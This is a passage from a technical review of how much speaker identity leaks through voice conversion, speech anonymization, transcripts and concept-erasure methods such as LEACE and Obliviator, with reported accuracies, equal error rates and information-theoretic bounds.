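Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 40 other speakers. They converted each speaker's speech to the voices of the remaining 39, making 31,200 conversions with each system. The attacker compared each conversion with three genuine recordings of every speaker and chose the closest match. The table compares TRIDENT with an ordinary ECAPA-TDNN and gives the minimum leakage that Fano's inequality implies for TRIDENT's accuracy.

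| Conversion system | ECAPA-TDNN | TRIDENT | Minimum leakage (of 5.32 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGAIN-VC | 10.87% | 97.79% | 5.05 |
| Diff-HierVC | 9.52% | 95.35% | 4.80 |
| DDDM-VC | 6.47% | 94.98% | 4.77 |
| VQVC+ | 11.15% | 94.36% | 4.71 |
| FreeVC | 6.28% | 93.69% | 4.65 |
| VQVC | 4.81% | 83.39% | 3.80 |
| BNE | 1.73% | 77.40% | 3.36 |

On FreeVC's output, the ordinary recognizer was right 6.28% of the time, which proves only that at least 0.03 bits leak. An attacker could learn slightly more, 0.04 bits, by recognizing the target speaker and ruling that person out as the source, because the test never converted anyone's speech to their own voice. TRIDENT was right 93.69% of the time on the same audio, which proves that at least 4.65 bits leak, nearly all of which the ordinary recognizer missed.

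The ordinary recognizer did worse than chance on BNE's output, probably because it usually classified the speech as the target speaker's, and the target was one of the 40 candidates and always the wrong answer. So a score at or below chance can mean that the recognizer is responding to another voice, even when plenty of information about the source remains.

Most of TRIDENT's advantage comes from its training data. Without the two additional branches, it still identified 86.54% of FreeVC's source speakers. But training on converted speech doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. Another recognizer, MFA-Conformer, reached only 22.12% on FreeVC, although Zhang and colleagues seem to have trained it on conversions as well, since its scores changed when they removed some conversion systems from the training set. It was also poor at recognizing undisguised voices, so its low score reflects its own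 weakness more than FreeVC's ability to hide the speaker.

*CATCH YOU AND I CAN* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack, Revelio, that shows how specialized this training can be. Revelio takes a genuine sample of the target's voice and removes the part of the converted speech's features that points in the same direction as the target's. What remains should depend more on the source. Deng, Chen and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of four conversion systems and tested each one on the other systems' output.

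An attacker trained on BNE's output identified the correct speaker out of 40 in 96.12% of cases. Attackers of the same design trained on the output of VQVC, VQVC+ and AGAIN-VC scored only 4.26%, 3.11% and 2.40% on BNE's output. Chance was again 2.5%, so any of these three tests alone would have made BNE appear to hide the speaker almost perfectly. Giving the BNE-trained attacker five seconds of speech instead of twenty had a smaller effect, reducing its accuracy to 88.24%.

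Revelio's 96.12% accuracy on BNE is also well above TRIDENT's 77.40%. By Fano's inequality, the higher accuracy raises the lower bound on leakage from 3.36 to 4.88 bits. The comparison is approximate because each team made its own conversions, and Revelio specialized in one system and was given a sample of the target's voice. Without that sample, it still reached 92.66%. TRIDENT covers many systems with a single model and seems to lose some accuracy on the hardest ones, so an attacker could exceed its figures.

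Zhang and colleagues also tested four of the systems with 100 speakers, and TRIDENT's average accuracy was 81.54%. For FreeVC, increasing the number of speakers from 40 to 100 lowered TRIDENT's accuracy from 93.69% to 72.98% and the Fano minimum from 4.65 to 4.01 bits. Most of the drop in the minimum comes from how the formula treats wrong guesses, rather than from lower leakage. With 100 speakers, the right one was in TRIDENT's top five 94.82% of the time, so even its wrong guesses helped narrow down who was speaking. Counting how often the right speaker was first, in the top three and in the top five gives a minimum of 4.84 bits with 40 speakers and 4.89 with 100, so the attacker learned about as much in both tests but had more people to tell apart in the second.

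TRIDENT did worse on conversion systems it had not trained on. After training on five systems, it identified 76.86% of the speakers behind VQVC+ conversions and 75.90% behind DDDM-VC conversions, compared with about 95% for each when its training included them. On StarGANv2-VC and AdaIN-VC, which it never trained on in any experiment, it identified 71.70% and 61.57%. Even the lowest accuracy is enough to prove a leakage of 2.33 bits. A new conversion system may therefore look safer at first than it will once attackers have trained on its output.

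Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Who is Speaking Actually?*, drew a much stronger conclusion from a speaker recognizer's failure, namely that voice conversion with AutoVC did not leak the source speaker's identity. Their system, VoxTracer, hides a mark of that identity in converted speech so that a company can trace misuse. To check that its success came from the mark and not from traces of the original voice, they made 10,000 conversions of 100 speakers with AutoVC, without the mark, and ran an ordinary speaker recognizer on them. It matched 1.84% to the right source, which they considered close to random matching.

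That conclusion does not follow, because the recognizer made 184 correct matches, and random matching would have produced roughly 100 (chance with 100 speakers is about 1%). Some of the excess may be luck, since many of the conversions share a speaker and a sentence. A larger problem is that nobody had trained the recognizer on converted speech. On FreeVC, an ordinary recognizer also scored only a few times chance, but an attacker trained on converted speech was right nine times out of ten. Neither Zhang nor Deng tested AutoVC, so we don't know how much it would leak to such an attacker. Even the small classifier that AutoVC's designers trained on the content code scored well above chance, although only on its training data.

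### What leaky output says about the code

TRIDENT and Revelio attack finished audio, but many systems share the code itself. If the code is the only path from the source recording to the output, it must leak at least as much as the output does. VQVC's decoder receives the source speech only as a sequence of codebook entries, so in TRIDENT's test those entries must contain at least about 3.8 bits of the speaker's identity, even after quantization.

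If information can reach the decoder by paths other than the code, output that reveals the source speaker shows only that the code and those paths together carry the speaker's identity. VQVC+, for example, adds connections that carry more detailed features from the encoder to the decoder. TRIDENT identified the source speaker 94.36% of the time for VQVC+, compared with 83.39% for VQVC. The added connections probably account for some of that difference, though the systems may also differ in other ways.

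Pitch is another common path for leakage. In *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025) studied a converter that gives its decoder the source's pitch curve as well as the content. Their leakage score is high when the converted voice resembles the source about as closely as it resembles the target. The score was 1.1 when source and target were both men with similar accents, ages and recording conditions. It rose to between 1.7 and 2.1 when only the recording environment differed, and to 6.5 when the source was a woman. Pitch could explain much of the last result, but Wellington and colleagues note that converting between sexes also causes more distortion. Each score comes from a single pair of speakers, so the exact values are not very reliable.

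Speaker information can also bypass the code through timing. One VoicePrivacy baseline transcribes speech into phonemes, replaces the voice, and alters the pitch and energy, but keeps the original length of every phoneme. *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025) uses this system as a test case for attacks based on phoneme lengths. Even the standard challenge attacker, trained on the system's output, had an equal error rate (EER) of only 27% to 28%. That figure combines the effects of timing and the other remaining traces of the speaker, so a designer would have to remove one path at a time to measure how much each contributes.

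Testing the code directly avoids the ambiguity. Deng and colleagues recorded six volunteers saying "Hello World" 50 times each and extracted the content codes from their four conversion systems. Linear classifiers identified the speaker from these codes with 88.0% to 100% accuracy, where chance is about 17%. How strongly this shows leakage depends on whether the classifiers were tested on recordings they had not trained on. If the code has enough dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labeling of only 300 recordings, even a random one. The volunteers also all said the same phrase, which makes differences between voices easier to find than in ordinary speech.

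An attack on the output can also miss leakage in the code. A decoder may ignore speaker information in the code and produce audio without it, but anyone who receives the code can still extract that information. A company that plans to share codes should therefore train its attacker on the codes, even if its converted speech has passed a leakage test.

### A competition among attackers

Researchers had paid little attention to the attacker's side of voice anonymization until the First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, according to *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026). In that competition, teams attacked seven anonymization systems from the 2024 challenge. Tomashenko and colleagues gave the teams 104,014 training recordings of 921 speakers, in both original and anonymized form, along with descriptions of all seven systems and, where available,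 their software.

Of 41 registered teams, 11 submitted valid results, with 55 entries in total. The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its previous value. This is a smaller improvement than TRIDENT made over an ordinary recognizer, but the starting point was stronger because the organizers had already trained their ECAPA-TDNN on anonymized speech.

One team had the best attacker against six of the seven systems. The team took a ResNet34 recognizer trained on ordinary speech and adapted it to the anonymized recordings by training a small number of added weights. ResNet34 was the weaker of the two designs on EnCodec's tokens, which is one more reason not to rely on a single recognizer. The remaining system randomly chose between two anonymization methods for each recording. The winner against that system combined several sets of training data and distorted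 some of the recordings to make its attacker more robust.

Tomashenko and her co-authors concluded that the 2024 evaluation had overestimated how well the best systems protect privacy, but that these systems still offered moderate protection, with an EER above 25%. In their later paper on the 2024 challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues report that the stronger attacks also changed the ranking of the systems. The VoicePrivacy organizers define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves, so a better attack could still bring the best systems' EER below 25%.

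## Adding adversaries, altered inputs or transcription to a bottleneck

A rate limit restricts how many bits a code carries but not what those bits describe. Designers have tried to control that too, by training the encoder against a speaker classifier, distorting the voice before encoding it, or transcribing speech to text. These methods can remove speaker information that would fit within the rate limit, but they usually also lose some of the words or the tone of voice.

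### Training against a speaker classifier

In adversarial training, the encoder learns to make a speaker classifier fail. This penalizes only information that helps the classifier, whereas a rate penalty applies to all information in the code. Adversarial training therefore pushes the encoder to remove speaker information even when the code has spare capacity. Unlike a plain bottleneck, it requires speaker labels.

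Gradient reversal, a common form of adversarial training, changes the encoder in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The encoder can achieve this by making the classifier consistently wrong. If there are two speakers and the classifier always names the wrong one, its answers still identify the speaker, and a new classifier trained on the finished code would learn to name the right one.

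Another version trains the encoder to leave the classifier undecided. If there are M speakers and the classifier gives speaker s a probability p(s), the encoder's penalty is

−log M − (1/M) Σ log p(s).

The penalty is zero when the classifier gives every speaker the same probability. But as with any adversary, a low penalty may only mean that the classifier is weak.

*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* used gradient reversal to try to hide gender, age and accent while preserving speaker identity. As the weight on the adversaries rose from 0.2 to 5, a linear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 91% to 67%, but the results of nonlinear probes for age and accent barely changed. Speaker matching also got worse, with the equal error rate rising from 24% to 40%.

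The study's bottleneck design split each embedding into a part for demographic traits and a remainder. Adversaries acted on the remainder, and a penalty discouraged correlation between the two parts. Probes identified gender from the remainder with 58% to 70% accuracy, but the remainder's equal error rate for matching speakers was between 41% and 69%, about as bad as guessing. Hiding gender inevitably conflicts to some extent with matching speakers, because if an embedding can match two recordings of the same person, anyone who knows the speaker's gender in one recording also learns it for the other.

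Only the broad pattern in these results deserves much weight. About 80% of the speakers were men, so always guessing "male" could beat many of the probes, and we can't infer from a score of 67% how much information about gender remains. The gender scores listed for the two weakest adversaries are also identical to the validation and test scores listed for embeddings with no adversary, which looks like a copying error.

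### Distorting the voice before encoding

With altered inputs, the encoder receives a distorted version of each training recording, and the decoder must reconstruct the original voice with the help of a speaker embedding. Because the distortion varies at random, the timbre the encoder receives is a poor predictor of the original timbre, so encoding it does little to improve the reconstruction. The method affects only the features it distorts. If it changes timbre but not pitch or rhythm, encoding pitch and rhythm still helps the reconstruction as much as before.

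*21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) combines distortion with an adversary of the second kind. The researchers wanted a codec for speech synthesis that would keep the voice from drifting when decoding speech in short pieces. Their encoder produces 50 frames a second, each with eight numbers that can take four values, which makes 16 bits per frame and 800 bits a second. The training data contain 41,481 speakers. Identifying one of them takes 15.3 bits, which would fit in a single frame and is under 2% of the bits in one second of speech.

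The distortion stretches the broad pattern of strong and weak frequencies that gives a voice its timbre by a random factor between 1.14 and 1.33, but leaves pitch and intonation unchanged. The largest factor is only 17% above the smallest, so the distorted timbre still roughly indicates the original. The adversary trains on distorted speech with the correct speaker labels, so it learns to use whatever speaker information the distortion leaves intact. Training then pushes the encoder to remove that information as well.

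Lindevelt and colleagues compared 21Codec with a version that had no adversary, no distortion and no speaker embedding:

| Measure | Without the additions | 21Codec |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker accuracy, all 5,000 test recordings | 7.36% | 5.14% |
| Speaker accuracy, 355 held-out recordings | 15.8% | 11.0% |
| Word error rate | 4.7% | 9.5% |

The additions cut the probe's accuracy by 30%, but accuracy remained far above the 0.002% expected from picking one of the 41,481 speakers at random. That baseline is probably too low. In training, 30% of the samples came from 44 audiobook readers, and if the test had the same mix, always naming the most common reader would be right at least 0.7% of the time. Even so, the code clearly leaks speaker identity, and the held-out recordings rule out memorization as the explanation. The true leakage may be higher than the probe measured, because the probe had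 the same design as the adversary that the encoder had learned to defeat.

The decoded speech seemed to carry much less information about the source speaker than the code did. When the decoder received a different person's embedding, an ordinary speaker recognizer gave the output a similarity of 0.28 to the source speaker and 0.76 to the target, compared with 0.19 for unrelated speakers. But nobody trained an attacker on this output, which made a large difference for other voice converters.

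The word error rate doubled, and it reached 14.0% when the codec changed the voice to another person's. This is likely in part because the frequencies that give a voice its timbre also distinguish vowels, so the distortion makes some words harder to encode. More training might lower the error rate, since Lindevelt and colleagues stopped after five days to save money, before training had fully converged. The two versions differ in three ways (the adversary, the distortion and the speaker embedding), so we can't tell how much each contributed to the benefit or to the extra errors.

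*SDP-Codec* removes the speaker's average pitch and pitch range from the pitch curve, combines the curve with features from a pretrained speech model, and passes both through one codebook of 300 entries. This bottleneck limits pitch as well as content, unlike in AutoVC's remedy for leaking pitch. The codec runs at about 450 bits a second and uses neither an adversary nor distortion.

A small classifier trained on SDP-Codec's codes identified the speaker of held-out recordings 6.87% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 15.5% of the time on LSCodec, which has the same rate but does distort voices in training, and 9.0% of the time on BiCodec, which has no explicit method for removing the speaker. SDP-Codec also had slightly fewer word errors than LSCodec, 5.5% against 5.7%. The three codecs differ in too many ways for this to show that distortion is useless, but a tight codebook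 with a suitable input can evidently do at least as well on the speaker test.

Hiding the speaker better sometimes increased word errors. A larger version of SDP-Codec reduced the classifier's accuracy to 4.45%, with a word error rate of 3.1%. Another codec, MSRCodec, had a word error rate of 1.7%, but the classifier identified 46.1% of speakers from its full code.

### Text as a bottleneck

Text is the tightest bottleneck in common use for speech. A speech recognizer transcribes the words, and a synthesizer reads them aloud in another voice. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute from a vocabulary of 50,000 produces at most 39 bits of text a second, about a twentieth of 21Codec's rate.

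Yet 39 bits is more than twice what is needed to identify one of 41,481 speakers. Text hides the voice mainly because a correct transcript of a sentence is the same whoever says it, so it reveals nothing about the speaker beyond what the words themselves reveal. Only transcription errors, which may depend on the speaker's accent, can reveal more.

The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge allows a comparison between text-based and other methods. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe 36 systems from 13 teams. Each system had to output speech and disguise every recording independently, while preserving the words and the emotion. The organizers counted word errors with a recognizer trained on ordinary speech. To measure emotion, they used a classifier that labeled recordings of ten actors as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The score was the percentage of recordings labeled correctly for each emotion,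 averaged across the four emotions, so guessing would give 25%.

The organizers did not combine privacy and usefulness into one score. They set minimum equal error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked the systems that met each one by word errors and by emotion. Of the 36 systems, 28 met the lowest requirement, 21 the second, 15 the third and only 6 the highest. Some of the results were:

| System | EER | Word error rate | Emotion score |
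|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Voice features blended from other speakers (T9) | 34.5% | 2.37% | 61% |
| Neural codec with emotion training (T10-2) | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| Text or voice conversion, chosen at random (T8-5) | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Text with added emotion features (T30-2) | 46.3% | 4.78% | 29.4% |
| Text only (T8-1) | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

The text-only system came closest to perfect concealment and kept most of the words, but its emotion score was barely above chance. The classifier recognized almost none of its sad recordings as sad. This is expected, because a transcript doesn't record tone of voice and the synthesizer has to generate one.

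Restoring the emotion without also revealing the speaker proved difficult. T30-2 supplemented the text with features derived from the original pitch, which lowered the EER by 3 points without improving the emotion score. T8-5 sent each recording through either the text system or a voice converter, so its results fell between those of the two methods. T10-2 seems to combine strong concealment with a good emotion score, but it did not follow the rules for preparing the attacker's training data, which may have weakened the attacker and inflated the EER.

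A learned code can lose as much emotion as text does and still leak more about the speaker. *DarkStream* (Quamer and Gutierrez-Osuna, 2025) tested a system that disguises speech in real time, with and without a 256-entry codebook. The codebook raised the EER from 6.9% to 22.7% against the stronger of two attackers, but it also raised the word error rate from 2.1% to 9.5% and cut the emotion score from 65% to 34%. The text-only system made fewer word errors and concealed speakers better, although it had the advantage of processing whole recordings, while DarkStream looked ahead by only 140 milliseconds.

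### What the words give away

The 49.5% result for text depends on the attacker. Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge in their Attacker Challenge paper that the standard attacker did not exploit similarities in what people said. Teams in that competition attacked seven systems, but not the text-only one.

A larger attacker can use speakers' words to identify them. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar pipeline that turns speech into text and back. The challenge's attacker had an equal error rate (EER) of 48.2% against this pipeline. Doubling the number of channels in the attacker's network lowered the EER to 34.8%. The original voice, pitch and timing never reach the synthesizer, so the larger attacker must have recognized people by their words.

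The explanation is that the test recordings come from audiobooks, and different people usually read different books, each with its own vocabulary. Franzreb and colleagues confirmed this by training an attacker only on the sequence of phonemes in the synthesized speech, without their durations, which gave an EER of 32.3%. With the larger attacker, the easiest person to identify had an EER of 7.9% and was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, published in 1899. On recordings of spontaneous conversations, the pipeline's EER was much higher, between 43% and 46%.

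Franzreb and colleagues therefore treat the text pipeline's score as the most privacy that a system can achieve on this test while keeping the words. On the same audiobooks, the 16-entry codebook that Champion and colleagues tested had an EER of 30% to 32%. An attacker might do nearly that well from the words alone, so much of the apparent leakage may come from the books rather than the voice. The comparison is rough because the attackers and test procedures differ.

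Outside audiobooks, transcripts can still contain a speaker's habits of wording and facts about their life. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) found that existing programs for identifying authors could also match speakers by their transcripts. The programs did considerably worse when the test controlled for topic, which suggests that they relied heavily on it.

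Large language models depend less on the topic. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gave them about 200 words from a podcast and 20 utterances by a known speaker, and had them score from 0 to 100 how likely both were to come from the same person. When the texts came from different episodes, the two best models, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, had EERs of 25% to 29%. When both came from the same episode, so the general subject could not distinguish the speakers, the EERs rose to between 32% and 35%. SentenceBERT, a standard text-comparison model, had an EER of 46% on that harder test, little better than chance. Some of the language models' success may still come from context, since a host and a guest play different roles in a conversation.

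GPT-5-mini and Llama had nearly the same EERs, but they differed at the low false-match rates that matter when an attacker searches for one person among many. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of different-speaker pairs, GPT-5-mini recognized 12.1% of the true matches and Llama only 1.1%. An attacker who used GPT-5-mini at that threshold to compare an anonymous transcript with 1,000 candidates would get about one false match and have a 12% chance of finding the right person. Neither model was trained for this task or was among the strongest available by late 2026, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

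The transcripts also revealed traits. GPT-5-mini could judge whether two speakers belonged to the same accent group (North American or other) with an EER of 27%. The EER was 38% for judging whether they were the same sex, and close to chance for age. The accent and sex labels came from software that analysed the recordings, so they contain some errors.

Releasing less text makes the speaker somewhat harder to identify. Cutting the anonymous sample from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's EER from 28.5% to 35.0% and Llama's from 28.1% to 32.8%. Giving the models less speech from the known speaker made a smaller difference. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) converted telephone calls to text and back to speech in a new voice. An attack using the voice failed, but one using the wording succeeded, and it improved as the attacker received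 more utterances from the same call.

No system that keeps a speaker's exact words can prevent an attacker from using them to identify the speaker, so the only option is to preserve the meaning instead. Aggazzotti and colleagues had language models paraphrase the transcripts, replace names and other personal details, and change the length of the utterances. Rewriting several utterances together worked better than rewriting them one at a time, since a person's habits can extend over many sentences. The rewriting reduced the attack's performance to around chance.

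Paraphrasing also lost some meaning. On one measure of similarity to the original, where an identical transcript scores 1, the paraphrases scored between 0.58 and 0.74. Models too small to follow the instructions scored about 0.5. GPT-5 had the best score, but it shortened the average utterance from 9.4 to 5.6 words or word fragments. The privacy result assumes the attacker has no paraphrased transcripts to train on. Someone with access to the same language model could produce such transcripts and look for habits that survive the rewriting.

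## Erasing a labelled concept from a representation

A bottleneck limits all the information in a representation in the hope that the unwanted attribute will be lost, whereas concept erasure targets that attribute directly. Erasure starts from labelled examples, such as biographies marked with each person's gender, and changes the representation so that predictors can no longer recover the label. Most methods work on the output of a finished model, without retraining it. Spare capacity is less of a problem than with a bottleneck, because erasure can remove the one bit that specifies gender and leave the rest alone. But it removes only labelled attributes, while a rate limit also applies to attributes that nobody foresaw.

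### Equal averages and LEACE

The strongest guarantees concern linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the concept does better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this is equivalent to every labelled group having the same average representation. A linear predictor's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average representation, so if the groups share the same average representation, they also share the same average output. For any convex loss, replacing the predictor's outputs with this average cannot increase the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well. Conversely, if the group averages differ, a predictor whose output varies slightly along the direction of the difference beats a constant guess under the usual logarithmic loss.

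Mapping every input to zero would also make the averages equal, so Belrose and colleagues looked for the smallest change that does. Among transformations that multiply the representation by a matrix and add a constant, the one with the smallest mean squared change is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ).

Here μ is the average representation. The matrix W whitens the data, removing correlations and giving every direction the same variance, and W⁺ reverses this. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened data vary together with the attribute. LEACE finds the part of each whitened representation that lies in those directions, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

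An attribute with two values has only one such direction, and the formula becomes

r(z) = z − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. Suppose there are two coordinates, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.6 between them. The groups differ only in their average on the first coordinate. An obvious remedy is to set that coordinate to 0 for everyone, which gives a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.6 times the second coordinate, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. The groups have the same average on the second coordinate, so they now have the same average on both, and the mean squared change is only 0.64.

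On a graph, both methods move each point horizontally. The obvious remedy moves it to the vertical axis, while LEACE moves it to a tilted line that is closer to most of the points.

### An attribute that LEACE leaves untouched

LEACE also fails on the earlier example with the four corners of a square. Suppose the two coordinates are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the attribute is whether they share a sign. Both groups already average (0, 0), so P has no direction to keep, and LEACE returns every input unchanged. An attacker who multiplies the two coordinates gets 1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't, and so recovers the full bit both before and after erasure.

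Giving the eraser the product as a third coordinate doesn't stop the attacker. The groups' averages now differ on that coordinate, so LEACE sets it to 0 for every input. But LEACE leaves the first two coordinates unchanged, and the attacker can multiply them again.

Belrose and colleagues thought linear erasure might be enough for neural networks because interpretability research suggests that networks often encode features as linear directions. This reasoning concerns what the network's own layers use, but an outside attacker can train any classifier on the representation, including a nonlinear one. To study whether a language model uses an attribute, Belrose et al. apply LEACE at each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing.

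In tests on real data, LEACE hid attributes much better from linear classifiers than from small neural networks. He and colleagues applied it to four vision models' representations of celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection. They chose 85 pairs of facial attributes, treating one of each pair as the task and the other as the attribute to hide. They measured how well classifiers could recover the hidden attribute using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen photo with the attribute gets a higher score than one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new photos, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the vision model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90.

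Linear attackers did slightly better than chance because LEACE estimates the averages from a sample, so its guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit it. On that data, a fitted linear probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so this test cannot detect leakage.

### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, March 2026) criticizes earlier methods that compute many nonlinear features and then erase the attribute linearly from them. Such methods stop only attackers that are linear in those features, which is the weakness in the attempt to erase the product. The paper's own method, Obliviator, tries to make the new representation statistically independent of the attribute.

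It relies on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether inputs with similar representations also tend to have the same attribute. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K contains the similarity of each pair of representations, L contains the similarity of their attributes (here 1 if they match and 0 otherwise), and H subtracts averages. In the example with matching signs, a typical bell-shaped similarity function might give 1 for two inputs at the same point, 0.37 for two that differ in one sign and 0.14 for two that differ in both. The average similarity is then 0.57 for pairs with the same attribute and 0.37 for pairs with different attributes, so HSIC is above zero even though the two groups have the same average representation. With this kind of similarity function, HSIC for the whole population is zero only if the representation and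 the attribute are independent.

Obliviator works in rounds, each with two steps. First, it trains a small network to lower the HSIC between the network's output and the attribute, while keeping the output dependent on the original representation, the current round's input and, if labels are available, the task. Second, it finds nonlinear functions of that output that correlate as strongly as possible with the information to be kept but not at all with the attribute. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. A network trained in a single round, without the second step, stopped improving before it had fully erased the attribute.

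The researchers measured attribute accuracy and task accuracy after each round, so their results form a curve showing how task accuracy changes as the attribute is erased. One test used BERT's representations of short biographies, with profession as the task and gender as the attribute. Two others used tweets with race labels based on dialect. When BERT was fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier methods still left attribute accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Without fine-tuning, they left it 8 to 12 points above. Obliviator brought attribute accuracy close to chance in all of these tests and kept more task accuracy than those methods at every level of erasure.

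Removing the last of the gender information took the most time. In a run on fine-tuned BERT that also used the profession labels, Obliviator took about 5 minutes to lower gender-prediction accuracy from 99.4% to 63%, and another 93 minutes to reach chance, 53.7%.

The loss of task accuracy depends heavily on how strongly the attribute correlates with the task label. Akbari and colleagues varied the proportions of African-American English and Standard American English among happy and sad tweets. With equal proportions, lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets were in Standard American English, the same erasure reduced it from 72.4% to 57.8%. The researchers blame biased estimates of HSIC in skewed samples. That may contribute, but with a correlation this strong, erasure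 would reduce sentiment accuracy even if the estimates were perfect, because someone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess its race label correctly 80% of the time.

Akbari and colleagues test against attackers more carefully than many earlier studies did. For each result, they report the highest accuracy from ten runs of two kinds of nonlinear classifier. A side experiment shows why this matters. After they erased gender with a single deep network, neural network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the representation to fewer dimensions, the neural networks matched the support vector machine. Obliviator's results also depend on attackers failing to recover the erased attribute, and Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee for nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

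### Reconstruction with enforced independence

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, proposed a simpler method that closely resembles voice conversion. An encoder e turns the original representation Z into an erased one, Z′ = e(Z). A decoder d receives Z′ and the attribute S and tries to reconstruct Z. Training minimizes

L = E‖Z − d(Z′, S)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z′, S).

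AutoVC has the same arrangement, with a speaker embedding in place of S, and Simai and colleagues cite it as a predecessor. In both, a user can convert an input by giving the decoder a different value of the attribute. AutoVC relied on a narrow code to remove the attribute, but Z′ has 512 numbers, only a third fewer than BERT's 768, which leaves ample room for gender. The HSIC term instead removes gender by directly penalizing the dependence between it and Z′. This resembles the adversarial training used for speech, but has no second network to train.

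The reconstruction term has a justification in information theory. When Z′ carries no information about S, the leakage identity gives

I(Z;Z′) = H(Z|S) − H(Z|Z′,S).

The encoder cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero if the decoder reconstructs perfectly. The main theorem is that if reconstruction is perfect and Z′ is independent of S, no other encoder with zero leakage and no added noise keeps more information about Z.

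This guarantee is limited because the theorem assumes independence instead of deriving it from the training method. The theorem proves that the code loses nothing unnecessary. It also assumes that Z consists of the attribute and remaining content independent of it, which is false for the biographies because professions differ in their share of women. Simai and colleagues say that training uses finite samples and may not reach the ideal conditions.

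Converting inputs correctly requires a further assumption about the remaining content, to rule out codes like the one in which 0 means "yes" for Alice and "no" for Bob. If both speakers say "yes" more often than "no", this code has more zeros for Alice than for Bob, so it is not independent of the speaker. It passes the independence test only if the two words are equally common.

In practice, the method does well. On the biographies, the researchers compared profession accuracy at similar levels of gender accuracy, using representations from four language models:

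| Language model | Gender accuracy (chance 53.7%) | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The higher figures for Obliviator generally come from the version that uses profession labels, which the new method doesn't need. Before erasure, a classifier could identify the profession from BERT's representations about 80.5% of the time, so erasure lowered that accuracy by six or seven percentage points. The researchers trained each system five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, so these numbers somewhat overstate typical performance. On LLaMA, a classifier could still identify gender well above chance after erasure.

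To test independence without relying on a classifier, Simai and colleagues compared the HSIC between the code and the race label with its value after shuffling the labels. They ran this test on 20 separate samples of tweets from each of two datasets. If the code and the label were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance. None failed with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000, 13 of 20 failed on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. Training had therefore made the dependence small but had not removed it. On the first dataset, a nearest-neighbour classifier guessed the race label from the code correctly 57.3% of the time, where chance is about 50%. By Fano's inequality, the code therefore contained at least 0.015 bits of information about the label, out of a possible one bit.

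The researchers also simulated violations of the assumption that the remaining content is independent of the attribute by making the attribute depend increasingly on one of three content factors. A neural network probe never predicted the attribute better than chance, and the two unrelated factors survived almost intact. The encoder removed more of the related factor as the dependence grew, which was necessary to hide the attribute.

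### Why two kinds of erasure conflict

LEACE, Obliviator and the reconstruction method are all designed to hide the attribute across the whole population. A hospital that shares data for diagnosis might care more about conditional leakage, which is what the representation reveals about age among patients with the same diagnosis. In November 2026, He and colleagues proved that no useful representation can prevent both kinds of leakage when the task and the attribute are associated.

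The proof for linear predictors takes a few lines. Let Y be the diagnosis and S the age group, and define

β = P(Y=1|S=1) − P(Y=1|S=0),

the difference between the two age groups in how common the condition is. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, a linear score computed from the representation has the same average for both age groups. Call this average g₁ for patients with the condition and g₀ for those without it. Then the overall average for older patients exceeds the average for younger ones by

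β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness for the whole population requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so sick and healthy patients have the same average score. In that case, a representation cannot be linearly guarded both for the whole population and within each diagnosis and still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis.

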